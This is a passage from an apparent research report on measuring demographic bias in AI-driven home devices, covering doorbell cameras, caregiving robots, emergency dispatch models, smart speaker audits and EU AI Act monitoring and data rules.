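The cause of the association is uncertain. The models must have been reacting to something in the frames, such as the buildings, the lighting or people's clothes. GPT-4's answers mentioned delivery workers more often in white neighbourhoods, including details such as a "high visibility vest". Those videos may have shown more delivery workers, or the model may have been more likely to recognise them there. The six activity categories are too broad to show which explanation is right, because a courier and a prowler can both approach a door and leave.

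Owners also choose which videos to post, and owners in one area may post more alarming ones than those in another. The measured factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' answers, so differences that nobody recorded could explain much of the rest. The study therefore gives good reason to investigate neighbourhood bias in home cameras, but it doesn't establish that the models would have treated the same scene differently in another neighbourhood.

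### How a matched test works

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Ring study with current models. The newer evidence comes mostly from *matched tests*, which change one attribute of the input and hold the rest fixed. A tester might write two identical descriptions of someone at a door, apart from the person's age, and ask the model about both. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the change. For numerical outputs,

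effect of the change = average over all pairs of (output for version B − output for version A)

The average effect can hide large effects on individual decisions. Suppose a camera assesses 1,000 pairs of clips and flags only version A in 50 pairs and only version B in another 50. The average effect is zero, but the attribute changed the decision in 10% of pairs. The tester should report how many decisions changed in each direction. Models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so the tester needs to repeat some inputs unchanged to see how often that happens.

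### Robots that read a description of a person

Household robots may use a language model to decide what to do. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, on sentences a robot might have to complete. In one, a household cleaning robot must decide how clean its owner wants the house. The researchers changed only the description of the person, using terms for age, disability, religion and other characteristics, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible endings.

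When asked which facial expression a robot should show, GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and paralysed people and happiness or surprise for almost everyone else. When asked to predict the state of someone's office, it gave "dirty" a probability of at least 80% for children, teenagers and people with ADHD, but rarely a noticeable probability for others. At least one of the models associated dirt with the word "Gypsy" but not with "Romani", although both can refer to the same people. A tester who tried only one word could have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model treats the group.

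Both models are old. The test also assumes that the description reaches the robot's prompt, which the researchers suggest could happen through conversation or computer vision. The sentences contain hardly any other information, whereas a real cleaning robot could look at the floor, so a stereotype would have less influence on its decision.

In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to imagine being a caregiving robot and describe its characteristics, its duties and a typical situation. Each prompt named one of 138 kinds of people to care for, such as a Bangladeshi person or a person with dementia. The descriptions for disabled people were less positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.125, compared with 0.153 both for groups defined by age and for those defined by race, ethnicity or nationality. Sentences were also shorter for the age and disability groups, at about 17 words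 compared with almost 19 for the other categories.

These differences do not show that a robot would give disabled people worse care. A description of helping someone in pain naturally contains gloomier words, and a person with dementia needs different help from a healthy thirty-year-old, so the cases are not alike even though the prompts differ in only one phrase. Korpan also compared the texts with a single response generated without a label, so chance features of that response could affect every comparison. Results would be easier to interpret for a task in which the label should make no difference, such as reminding someone to take a tablet at eight o'clock.

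### Changing a face but not the background

Photographs are harder to match than sentences because race or gender may be associated with clothes, lighting or background. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people at work and used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each. The versions differed in apparent race and gender, while the background, pose and clothes stayed the same. They then questioned five vision-language models (models that answer questions about images), including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

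Changing only the face changed the answers. The models tended to pick men when they had to choose which of two people earned more, and women when they had to choose whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. A manufacturer therefore has to test the question its camera actually answers, because results for another question may show a gap in the opposite direction.

The researchers also compared Gemini's answers about the edited photographs with its answers about an earlier collection of ordinary photographs, where the backgrounds varied. They scored how far the answers for each group differed from those for everyone. On a question about salary, the score was lower in the edited photographs for every group, and for Black people it fell from 19.4 to 3.9. But on a question about education, the score for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9. Backgrounds may therefore exaggerate some differences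 and hide others, although the two collections also contain different people, which could account for part of the change.

The editing can unintentionally alter how old someone looks, their expression or their hair slightly, and the models may react to those changes. More importantly for doorbells, a test that keeps the background fixed cannot detect an effect of the background, so it would have missed the association with neighbourhood in the Ring videos. Jain and colleagues doubt that anyone could change the apparent racial makeup of a neighbourhood in a video without also changing other things, because racial makeup is closely related to income and house prices.

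The wording of the questions can also affect a test's result. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five small open models whether people in 5,010 photographs had each of 100 personality traits. They used five versions of each question, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?" The models' answers differed significantly between versions, so a test with one wording may miss a bias that another would reveal.

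Unlike a matched test, this study compared photographs of different people. Its bias score, which runs from 0 to 100, counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings produces a statistically significant difference between groups. If the five tests were independent, a perfectly unbiased model would still score about 23 on average. All five models scored at least 98, but with thousands of photographs even tiny differences can be statistically significant, and the score doesn't measure how large the differences are.

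### Tests of newer models on emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the Ring study that uses newer models. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on written emergency calls. The models assigned each call a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each of the 15 calls had two versions that differed in one detail about a person's religion, gender or race. The researchers ran every version 30 times per model in each of two languages, English and Mandarin, producing 19,800 responses.

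Changing the detail had a larger effect when the situation was less clear. In six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, it moved the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In the nine more ambiguous calls, the average was 0.207 levels. Every change of at least half a level in a model's average priority came from an ambiguous call. This matters for home cameras because much of what happens at a front door is ambiguous.

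The effects also differed in direction. When a man left a bag in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the average priority by 0.385 levels in English. When a man stood near a monument with a backpack, similar signs lowered it by 0.233 levels, mainly because of large changes in a few models. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels. The lower priority may spare an innocent man an encounter with the police, but it may also delay help for the caller.

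The race comparison uses one version that mentions a Black man and another that gives no racial description, so it shows the effect of adding a description but not whether "a white man" would have had the same effect. The 30 runs also carry less information than 30 independent ones, because they consisted of ten combinations of opening and closing phrases, each used three times, with the models set to minimise randomness.

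### What matched tests lose by leaving the home

A matched test isolates the effect of one change on one model, with particular prompts and inputs, but it does not measure how often such inputs occur. Suppose a visitor's apparent age changes the share of clips that a camera flags by 10 percentage points when the situation is ambiguous and not at all otherwise. The average effect is 0.2 points if 2% of clips are ambiguous and 4 points if 40% are. Estimating the actual share of ambiguous clips requires data from real homes.

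Tests usually cover the model alone and leave out the rest of the product. A doorbell has to detect motion before its model processes any video, and the app then determines whether to send a notification. Either step can widen a gap or remove it. These tests also leave out the owner, who may ignore an alert about one visitor and call the police about another.

Matched tests can miss gaps that arise because groups own different devices. In the earlier example, a tester who played recordings from both groups to a new speaker would find identical success rates and miss the 7.5-point gap in people's homes. Monitoring would reveal that gap, but the overall rates wouldn't show that old devices caused it. A manufacturer can therefore learn more by using both methods. If its monitoring data showed a gap, it could form a hypothesis about the cause and design a matched test to check it.

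### When a monitor stays silent

A monitor that raises no alarm provides evidence of equal treatment only if it would probably have raised one had there been a gap. Let g be the auditor's estimate of the chance of a gap before seeing the results, d the chance that the monitor detects such a gap, and a the chance of a false alarm. Then

chance of a gap after no alarm = g × (1 − d) / [g × (1 − d) + (1 − g) × (1 − a)]

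Suppose the auditor starts with a 30% estimate of the chance that a gap exists, and the monitor raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. If the monitor would detect a real gap 95% of the time, getting no alarm lowers the estimate from 30% to about 2%. If it would detect a real gap only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 27%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

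Too little data is one reason for a low detection rate, but even a monitor with millions of observations can miss unequal treatment if opposite effects cancel, as when an update widens the gap in some homes and closes it in others. In the English emergency calls, the same kind of religious cue changed the priorities of the abandoned bag and the monument in opposite directions, so the average of the two results is a rise of only 0.076 levels, much smaller than either change. A company that monitored only its English-speaking customers could also underestimate the problem, because changing a person's gender had about twice as large an effect in Mandarin as in English, averaged over all the calls.

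A gap can also be small because the system hardly distinguishes between inputs. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could recognise what people were doing in videos. Accuracy varied little between demographic groups, with a standard deviation below 2.3 percentage points, but 66% to 88% of answers were "standing", depending on the model. A model that gives this answer for nearly everyone will be about equally accurate for two groups if their members stand equally often in the test videos. That similar accuracy reveals little about how the model would treat the two groups when someone has fallen at home.

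A model can treat all groups equally and still treat them all badly. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 photographs of faces, with questions that could not be answered from a face, such as whether someone was more likely to be a police officer or a suspect. The right answer was "Cannot tell". Llama 3.2 Vision gave some other answer 99% of the time on questions about people's roles or status. Its rates for different groups were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, so a monitor that tracked only the gap would have rated it almost perfectly fair.

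FairLens also shows how a fixed tolerance can miss a large relative difference. On health questions, the model InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers about 0.1% of the time for Asian people and 0.9% for Black people. The gap of 0.8 points would pass a 3-point tolerance, although one rate is nine times the other. However, 0.1% is only about one answer here, and the researchers did no significance tests, so the ratio could easily be due to chance.

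The most direct way to test a monitor is to create a gap deliberately, as Roy and colleagues did with their synthetic patients. A manufacturer could copy last year's logs, randomly change 5% of Group B's successes to failures and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. If it does in 90 out of 100 such trials, then getting no alarm on the real data is fairly good evidence against a similar gap.

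This procedure checks the calculations but not the logs. If the system mishears a command, sets a fifty-minute timer by mistake and logs it as a success, the monitor won't count the failure. The company could test the whole process by asking people from known groups to give scripted commands in their homes, then checking whether the monitor counts the failures the participants observe. Each test covers only one group and one kind of failure, so a monitor that reliably detects misheard timers among older users may still miss them among people who stutter.

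## How outsiders test a closed consumer device

A manufacturer can check its monitoring against its own logs, but a university, newspaper or consumer group has to work with what it can buy, record or persuade people to share. Outsiders who play a known sentence to a smart speaker do have one advantage, since they already have the reference label that the manufacturer's logs lack.

### Seven routes to evidence

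| Route | What an outsider can see | Main costs | Can it run continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech played to bought devices | Whether each known command got the right response | Voices, rooms and playing time | Yes, if the set-up stays the same |
| Invented user profiles | What a company infers from an account's history | A new account, and often a device, for each profile | Only in batches, with weeks of waiting |
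| Network traffic | When a device sends data, how much and to whom, but not the content | A router and skilled analysis | Yes, on the auditor's own network |
| Developer interfaces | What a company's speech service returns for a given recording | Usage fees | Yes, until the company changes the service |
| Users' own data exports | Past requests and sometimes recordings | Consent and help for each user | In instalments, as users must ask again |
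| Donated data | Exports from many users, pooled | Recruitment and secure storage | While people keep donating |
| Panels of volunteer homes | Real commands and what happened in the room | Equipment, visits and transcription | In principle, but staff and volunteers tire |

Only the last three routes capture what people actually say at home. *ESCAPE* (2017) presented a program that downloaded participants' Echo histories after they signed in to Amazon. The researchers then had to work out which resident had made each request, using a classifier they had tested on only one man and one woman. *Intelligent Virtual Assistant knows Your Life* (2018) used internal Alexa cloud interfaces that its researchers had identified themselves. Amazon can break either route without notice by changing a web page or an internal interface. *Screen or No Screen?* (2023) instead used Amazon's own privacy portal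 to analyse 4,350 requests from consenting older adults.

*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) points out that Amazon account owners can listen to recordings of anyone who has used their Alexa devices. An owner who donates a full Alexa history may therefore also donate recordings of housemates or guests without their consent.

Logs also leave out what happened in the room. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), researchers placed 15 smart speakers with older adults for four weeks each and matched audio recordings to the Alexa logs. They collected 2,552 exchanges, although one recorder failed. The speakers were cheap, at a market price of $50, but people had to transcribe and code the recordings. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a more detailed, longitudinal case study of voice assistant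 use in Down syndrome. A case study like this can show how requests fail, but not how often they fail for a whole group.

Recording at home can also worry ethics committees. In a trial of a privacy filter for smart speakers, *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019), reviewers raised concerns about stored recordings and transcripts, so the researchers kept only counts. That protects residents, but nobody can later check whether the software counted correctly.

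### Replaying the same voices two years later

The closest precedent for a repeated audit of home assistants comes from Klick, a Canadian healthcare technology company. Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, recorded 46 employees saying "Tell me about" followed by the brand and generic names of 50 common medicines. They played the recordings to three assistants and counted how often each responded about the right medicine. Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, replayed the same recordings two years later.

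| Assistant | Canadian accents, 2019 | Foreign accents, 2019 | Everyone, 2019 | Everyone, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 53.0% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| Siri | 57.0% | 48.8% | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Google Assistant | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

In 2019 the accent gaps for Alexa and Siri were statistically significant. In 2021 the researchers found no significant interaction between accent and assistant, and concluded that the technology had become more usable for different people. The evidence for that is weak. An interaction test measures whether the accent gap differs between assistants, so the result would also be negative if all three assistants had the same gap. The study included only 12 speakers with foreign accents, four of them British. The researchers had also replaced a first-generation Echo with a fourth-generation one and used newer phones, so they could not tell whether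 any improvement came from better software or better microphones.

The choice of commands also mattered. Before the 2019 test, all three assistants understood three easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", in every voice. An audit with only such questions would have missed the 11-point gap that Alexa showed on questions about medicines in the same voices.

### The Echo audit

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023), the fullest outside audit of a smart speaker, examined who collects data from Amazon's Echo speakers and whether anyone uses it to target advertisements. The researchers invented nine users with one interest each, and gave each user a separate Amazon account, Echo, browser profile and internet address. A tenth user, the control, had the same equipment but no *skills*, the third-party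 apps that add functions to Alexa.

For each interest, the researchers installed the 50 skills with the most reviews, 450 skills in total. A computer spoke each skill's sample commands in a synthetic voice, and a small computer acting as a router recorded the traffic. Encryption hid the content but not the destinations. The researchers removed each skill before installing the next so that they could tell which one had caused the traffic.

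Four of the 450 skills did not load. The other 446 all contacted Amazon, 31 also contacted third parties, and two also contacted their developers' own servers. Advertising and tracking services made up 8.3% of the traffic according to the paper's table, or 9.4% according to its text. Six skills contacted such services even though they played no advertisements and Amazon's rules did not allow them to.

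The researchers could not tell from the router what Amazon did with the data afterwards, so they looked for its effects on the web. They logged each user's browser in to the matching Amazon account and visited 200 websites where advertisers' bids to show an advertisement are visible in the browser. They did this six times after installing the skills and 25 times after talking to them. The table gives bids per thousand views after the conversations.

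| Invented user's interest | Median bid | Mean bid | Significantly higher than control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | 0.099 | 0.267 | Yes |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | Yes |
| Fashion | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Pets | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Religion | 0.120 | 0.323 | Yes |
| Navigation and travel | 0.099 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | No |
| Wine and other drinks | 0.065 | 0.313 | No |
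| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No |
| None (control) | 0.030 | 0.153 | |

Installing skills without using them made no clear difference. After the conversations, advertisers bid significantly more for six of the nine users. The abstract's figure of bids up to 30 times higher compares the highest bids for the health and fitness user with the control's average. That user's bids were not significantly higher overall. Each interest had only one account, so a quirk of the account could be mistaken for an effect of the interest, though the lack of a clear difference before the conversations makes this less likely.

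The advertisements themselves gave weaker evidence. The researchers received 20,210 and examined the 334 that came from Amazon or from companies whose skills they had installed. Only a few matched a user's interests. For example, Amazon advertised a dehumidifier seven times to the health and fitness user, who had an air quality skill. Amazon's replies to requests for the users' data gave more direct evidence, listing inferred interests for three of the nine users. The replies took about 12 days on average, and a later set left out the interest files for five of the ten accounts.

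Iqbal and colleagues also read the skills' privacy policies. Only 188 skills had a working link to a policy, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon. Amazon's own pages did not say that it used Echo interactions to target advertisements until after the researchers released a preprint, so outsiders can prompt a correction without the manufacturer's cooperation.

### What voice assistants infer about their users

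*Echoes of Privacy* studied the profiles that voice assistant makers build themselves. Over 20 months, the researchers put 24,530 queries to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri while posing as invented users, such as one whose questions suggested they rented their home. They then used the companies' disclosure tools to see which labels the companies had given each account. In the main experiments, in summer 2024, they used ten new accounts per label.

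| Platform | Label the researchers aimed for | Accounts that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Renter | 80% |
| Google | Married | 70% |
| Google | Advanced degree | 50% |
| Google | Single | 30% |
| Google | In a relationship | 10% |
| Google | Lower levels of education, high or low income, parent | 0% |
| Alexa | Seven shopping interests, after commands such as adding an item to a list | 100% |
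| Alexa | The same interests, after general questions | 0% |
| Siri | None found | |

Google had labelled 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners before anyone used them, so the researchers did not count that label as a success. With ten accounts per label, the percentages are rough. Seven correct labels out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

The paper gives Google's average accuracy as 48% for voice and 63% for the web, but the voice average leaves out two labels that scored zero. With those labels included, so that both averages cover the same seven, voice accuracy is 34%.

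In spring 2023, Google assigned four of the labels correctly 80% of the time on average. When the researchers repeated the test in summer 2024, the figure was 20% according to the paper's text, or 25% according to its table, and labels took about 16 days to change instead of five. The researchers could not explain the decline because they could not see what Google had changed.

### Turning these designs into tests of service

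Both projects measured how companies use data and build profiles, not whether an assistant works worse for some people. Their designs also hide unequal service. Iqbal and colleagues used one synthetic voice for every user. *Echoes of Privacy* used recordings of one researcher, and the team supervised the experiments to make sure the assistants understood every query. A fairness audit has to count the queries an assistant does not understand.

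An auditor could adapt the Echo audit by keeping the commands the same and varying the voices. The auditor would play the same script to ten new Echos, using voices from Group A for five and voices from Group B for the other five. Swapping the groups between devices halfway through would keep a faulty microphone from being mistaken for an accent gap. The auditor could also monitor traffic at the router to detect missed wake words, which manufacturers' logs usually don't show. If the speaker sent no burst of data after a recording of the wake word was played, it probably missed the word.

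The data requests used in both studies would then provide the transcripts Amazon had stored, and the auditor could compare them with the script. An auditor could also run a matched test of whether profiles lead to unequal treatment, asking for the same advice in the same voice through accounts that Google had labelled as renters and accounts it had labelled as homeowners.

### Why a cloud speech service is an imperfect stand-in

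Developers can send recordings straight to a company's speech recogniser over the internet, which is much quicker than playing them to a smart speaker. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the Stanford study mentioned earlier, used this method to test the five companies' services. It used interview excerpts from 73 Black and 42 white people, and matched the excerpts by age, gender and length. The average word error rate was almost twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The systems are long out of date, but the study's design is still instructive.

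This method lets researchers control the input. The researchers found 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Amazon's error rate on them was 18% for Black speakers and 8% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. Since the words were the same, the researchers attributed the gap mainly to how the systems processed pronunciation and rhythm. Regional accents may have contributed, because the white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States.

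The gap on a smart speaker at home could be larger or smaller than the gap in the cloud service. The excerpts lasted 17 seconds on average, and the researchers left out interviews with significant background noise and passages where people talked over each other. Someone cooking, by contrast, gives a command of a few words from across the room, and the device first has to detect the wake word. The device may also run a different recogniser from the one its maker sells to developers, and the assistant may correct some of the recogniser's mistakes.

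The services were not quite comparable either. Apple's transcribed the audio as it arrived, while the others seemed to wait for the whole excerpt, which may be why Apple's made the most errors.

A cloud service is still useful for early warnings. An auditor could send it the same recordings every night and start a test on real speakers when the results change. Alexa's developer tools would allow a test closer to the device. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, they give the developer of a skill the transcript of a request but not the audio. An auditor who built a skill and played known sentences to it would need only the transcript.

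### How the Ring videos became available

The 928 Ring videos described earlier came from a collection of 519,027 that owners had shared publicly between 2016 and 2020. Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022), in *The Cop In Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, studied Neighbors, the app on which Ring owners share footage. Jain and colleagues explain that the app's requests to Amazon for posts were unencrypted, which made it possible to collect the posts automatically.

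Calacci collected the posts in March 2020, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023), which used the same collection. The Markup also obtained 202,552 emails that Ring's service had sent to the Los Angeles police, but these began in July 2020, five months after the last post in the collection. Because the two sources covered different versions of the app and different users, The Markup reported the findings from each separately. Public records requests were also unreliable, since only seven of the 25 cities The Markup asked provided data at first.

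An audit that depends on such an accident cannot follow homes over time, because the company can end the access by encrypting the requests or changing the server, and has good security reasons to do so. Researchers can still compare successive models fairly by running them on the old videos. But those videos show the cameras, streets and delivery uniforms of 2019, and developers may by then have trained models on some of the public posts.

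The collection also depends on who posts. In Los Angeles, The Markup counted 3.5 posts per 1,000 residents in richer neighbourhoods and 0.5 in the poorest. Jain and colleagues found few videos of people with dark skin in their first random draw, so they searched for more, and the added videos made up 15% of the final sample. This made the comparison by skin tone more precise, but it means the sample cannot be used to estimate how often a doorbell films each group.

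### A monthly speaker audit

To track a gap over time, an outsider needs a test that does not depend on accidents. The following design compares two groups of speakers every month.

| Element | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | 100 people from each group, recorded once | The same voices return every month |
| Commands | 40 per person, with the same wording for everyone | Neither group gets harder requests |
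| Rooms | One furnished room, first quiet and then with a television on | Background noise may affect the groups differently |
| Devices | Three speakers of one model, each with its own copy of the room | One faulty speaker cannot decide the result |
| Software | Version numbers, settings and the time of every command | Sudden changes can be dated |

Recruiting people to record commands is probably the hardest part. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 170,413 recorded music commands that the speaker manufacturer Sonos has published for research. The recordings come from 1,038 people in the United States and are labelled with their age, gender and dialect region. A contractor paid them $15 to $40 an hour. Children were difficult to recruit and recorded only about half as many commands each as most adults. Even a collection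 of this size has few recordings from some groups. In the part reserved for testing, Asian non-native speakers aged 55 or over supplied about 100 recordings, probably all from one person.

Synthetic voices would be cheaper than human speakers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested AI models with cloned voices of an American, a British and an Indian speaker, and found much the same biases as with ordinary synthetic speech. However, three clones cannot represent the variety within an accent, and the result does not extend to children or people with slurred speech. Speaking speed affected the models more than loudness did, so auditors should not alter people's natural pace.

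The 40 commands should range from easy to hard, because easy ones alone can hide a gap. Sekkat and colleagues count a command as correct only if the system identifies both the action and every detail, such as the artist and the song. The monthly audit could apply the same rule to what the smart speaker does, for example by setting a timer and then asking how much time is left. The auditor should keep some commands secret and replace them from time to time, since a manufacturer that knew the whole script could train its model on it.

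The Sonos recordings are clean and close to the microphone, and Palanica and colleagues placed their loudspeaker right beside each device. A loudspeaker three metres away would be more realistic, although it still wouldn't capture how people raise their voices when the television gets loud.

With two noise conditions, each device receives 200 × 40 × 2 = 16,000 commands. At one a minute, the interval *Echoes of Privacy* used, this takes 11 days. If the commands alternate between the groups, an update on the sixth day affects both. Paying 200 volunteers $40 each for an hour would cost at most $8,000, and the speakers might cost $150, so rooms and staff would probably be the main expense.

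The audit would measure changes more precisely than the gap itself. Suppose one smart speaker carries out 95% of Group A's commands and 88% of Group B's, and any two results from the same voice have a correlation of 0.2. Each voice gives 80 commands, so the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.2 = 16.8, and the 8,000 commands per group give about as much information as 476 independent ones. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±3.5. Doubling the number of voices would reduce the margin to ±2.5, but doubling the number of commands per voice would barely change it.

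But most of that uncertainty cancels out when the auditor compares two consecutive months, if each voice is as easy or hard to understand in both. The margin for the change in the gap is then only about ±1.1 points. That figure applies only to these 200 people, because an update could affect others with the same accent differently.

### What a test device says about other homes

Auditors need to record version numbers, but these are not enough, because the model in the cloud can change while the version numbers of the software on the phone and the speaker stay the same. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, audited the privacy settings of Google Home, Alexa and Siri in September and October 2025. They did not test for unequal service, but they listed their software precisely, including four versions of the Alexa app in those two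 months.

Manufacturers often release an update to a few homes first. If the manufacturer chooses 20% of homes at random, an auditor with three speakers has a 51% chance of having none with the update. The auditor would need 14 speakers to be 95% sure of having at least one with the update, or 59 if only 5% of homes have it. Speakers in one laboratory may also receive updates together, so buying more might not help. Volunteers in different places who each play a few standard recordings a week would be more likely to include someone with an updated speaker, but the auditor would have less control over the rooms.

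Personalisation also makes a test account differ from a real household's. A new account shows how the speaker responds to an unfamiliar voice, while a family's speaker may have adapted to the parents for years. Playing 200 voices to one account could also confuse the personalisation in a way that no household would. The auditor could reset the test accounts every month to measure performance before the speaker adapts, and keep a few others without resets, in which the same four voices talk every day, one much less than the rest. A gap between voices that grew only in the accounts without resets would point to personalisation, but its size would still depend on which voices the auditor chose and how much each one talked.

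### The dispute over access

Manufacturers could solve some of these problems by giving auditors more access, but they have serious reasons not to. The first is privacy. Household recordings contain children, guests and arguments, and every additional person who can listen adds risk. However, an auditor who buys a speaker and pays people to talk to it needs no customer data. To study real use, auditors can ask volunteers to share their data, or the company can release totals. The Markup did not publish the Ring posts but offered them to journalists and academic researchers who explained how they would use them.

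Iqbal and colleagues suggest equipping Echo speakers with a debugging interface that would let auditors see directly what data the device shares. But a burglar or an abusive partner might exploit the same interface in an ordinary home. The manufacturer could restrict the interface to registered test devices, but would then know which devices the auditors were watching and could treat them differently. Auditors would still have to buy some ordinary speakers anonymously and check that they gave the same results as the test devices.

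Manufacturers also want to protect trade secrets, since detailed scores and logs could help a competitor copy a model. Scores can shorten some audits, but the monthly audit above does not need them. It would benefit more from three features that would reveal little to a competitor: a code that changes whenever the cloud model changes, a notice that an account is part of a trial, and a setting that turns personalisation on or off.

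A company can also hire auditors and show them its systems in confidence. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which Apple helped to fund, was written by researchers who have worked both as outsiders and as contractors. They say this made them aware of the barriers outsiders face. Company funding does not make the work wrong, but a company that pays for an audit may also want to decide whether to publish it. Auditors can guard against this by securing publication rights before they see any results.

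## Laws that require, permit or obstruct monitoring

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal consumer law requires manufacturers of ordinary smart speakers to compare how well the speakers work for different groups. A doorbell camera that recognises faces may come under a monitoring duty in the EU, but not before December 2027. Other laws determine who may collect the data required for a voluntary comparison.

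### Home products and the high-risk category

The EU's AI Act (2024) reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and places most of them on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), many consumer systems, "such as smart home appliances", fail at least one of these conditions.

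In the Commission's heating examples, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component if its failure would lead only to discomfort or a higher bill.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, clarified these limits. Software used only for convenience, automation or user assistance in matters unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs an independent assessment only because of radio interference does not meet the assessment condition. This probably keeps most smart speakers out of the category, since EU product law covers them mainly as radio equipment.

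An assistant sold to detect falls is a harder case. The Commission's draft counts detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, but the product would also have to be one that requires an independent assessment. For robots that count as machinery, the July amendment moved the duties into machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements there, including post-market monitoring, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

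A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists all such uses, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard names three biometric ones: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, excludes from this category any identification in which people knowingly take part, such as by a sensor at the door. A resident who looks into a camera to unlock the door takes part knowingly, unlike a courier who puts down a parcel.

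A doorbell that names visitors therefore looks high-risk, although its manufacturer could argue that the identification is not "remote". Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that its Familiar Faces feature was designed for people close enough to the door for the owner to see and greet them. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people.

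### The monitoring duty and its postponement

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a monitoring plan and to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

The article does not mention comparing groups. Other requirements imply it indirectly, such as examining training and test data for bias and, where appropriate, describing in the instructions how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how often to measure it. A provider's monitoring plan could therefore comply even if it would take years to detect a gap affecting a small group, unless an authority objected.

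The July amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
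| Products and safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it has no high-risk systems to apply to until these dates.

Products already on sale may stay exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a doorbell model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A doorbell launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the monitoring duty for years. Replacing its face recogniser might count as a significant change, but the amendment gives no examples. A company could avoid the question by keeping the old recogniser, even if a new one would work better for people for whom the old one works badly.

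### When a company may use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, and biometric data that identify someone. Age and sex are not among them, so a company can compare older and younger users on an ordinary legal basis. Comparing people with and without a speech impairment involves health data, so it needs a special justification.

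Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. It extends the same permission to other AI systems, but only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A smart speaker that often fails to work for people of one ethnic origin might meet this test, since EU law bans ethnic discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Small differences between ethnic groups in how well the speaker finds songs might not meet it.

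The permission comes with conditions that suit a single investigation better than continuous monitoring:

| Condition | Likely effect on a smart speaker's manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | It must first rule out synthetic voices and anonymous totals |
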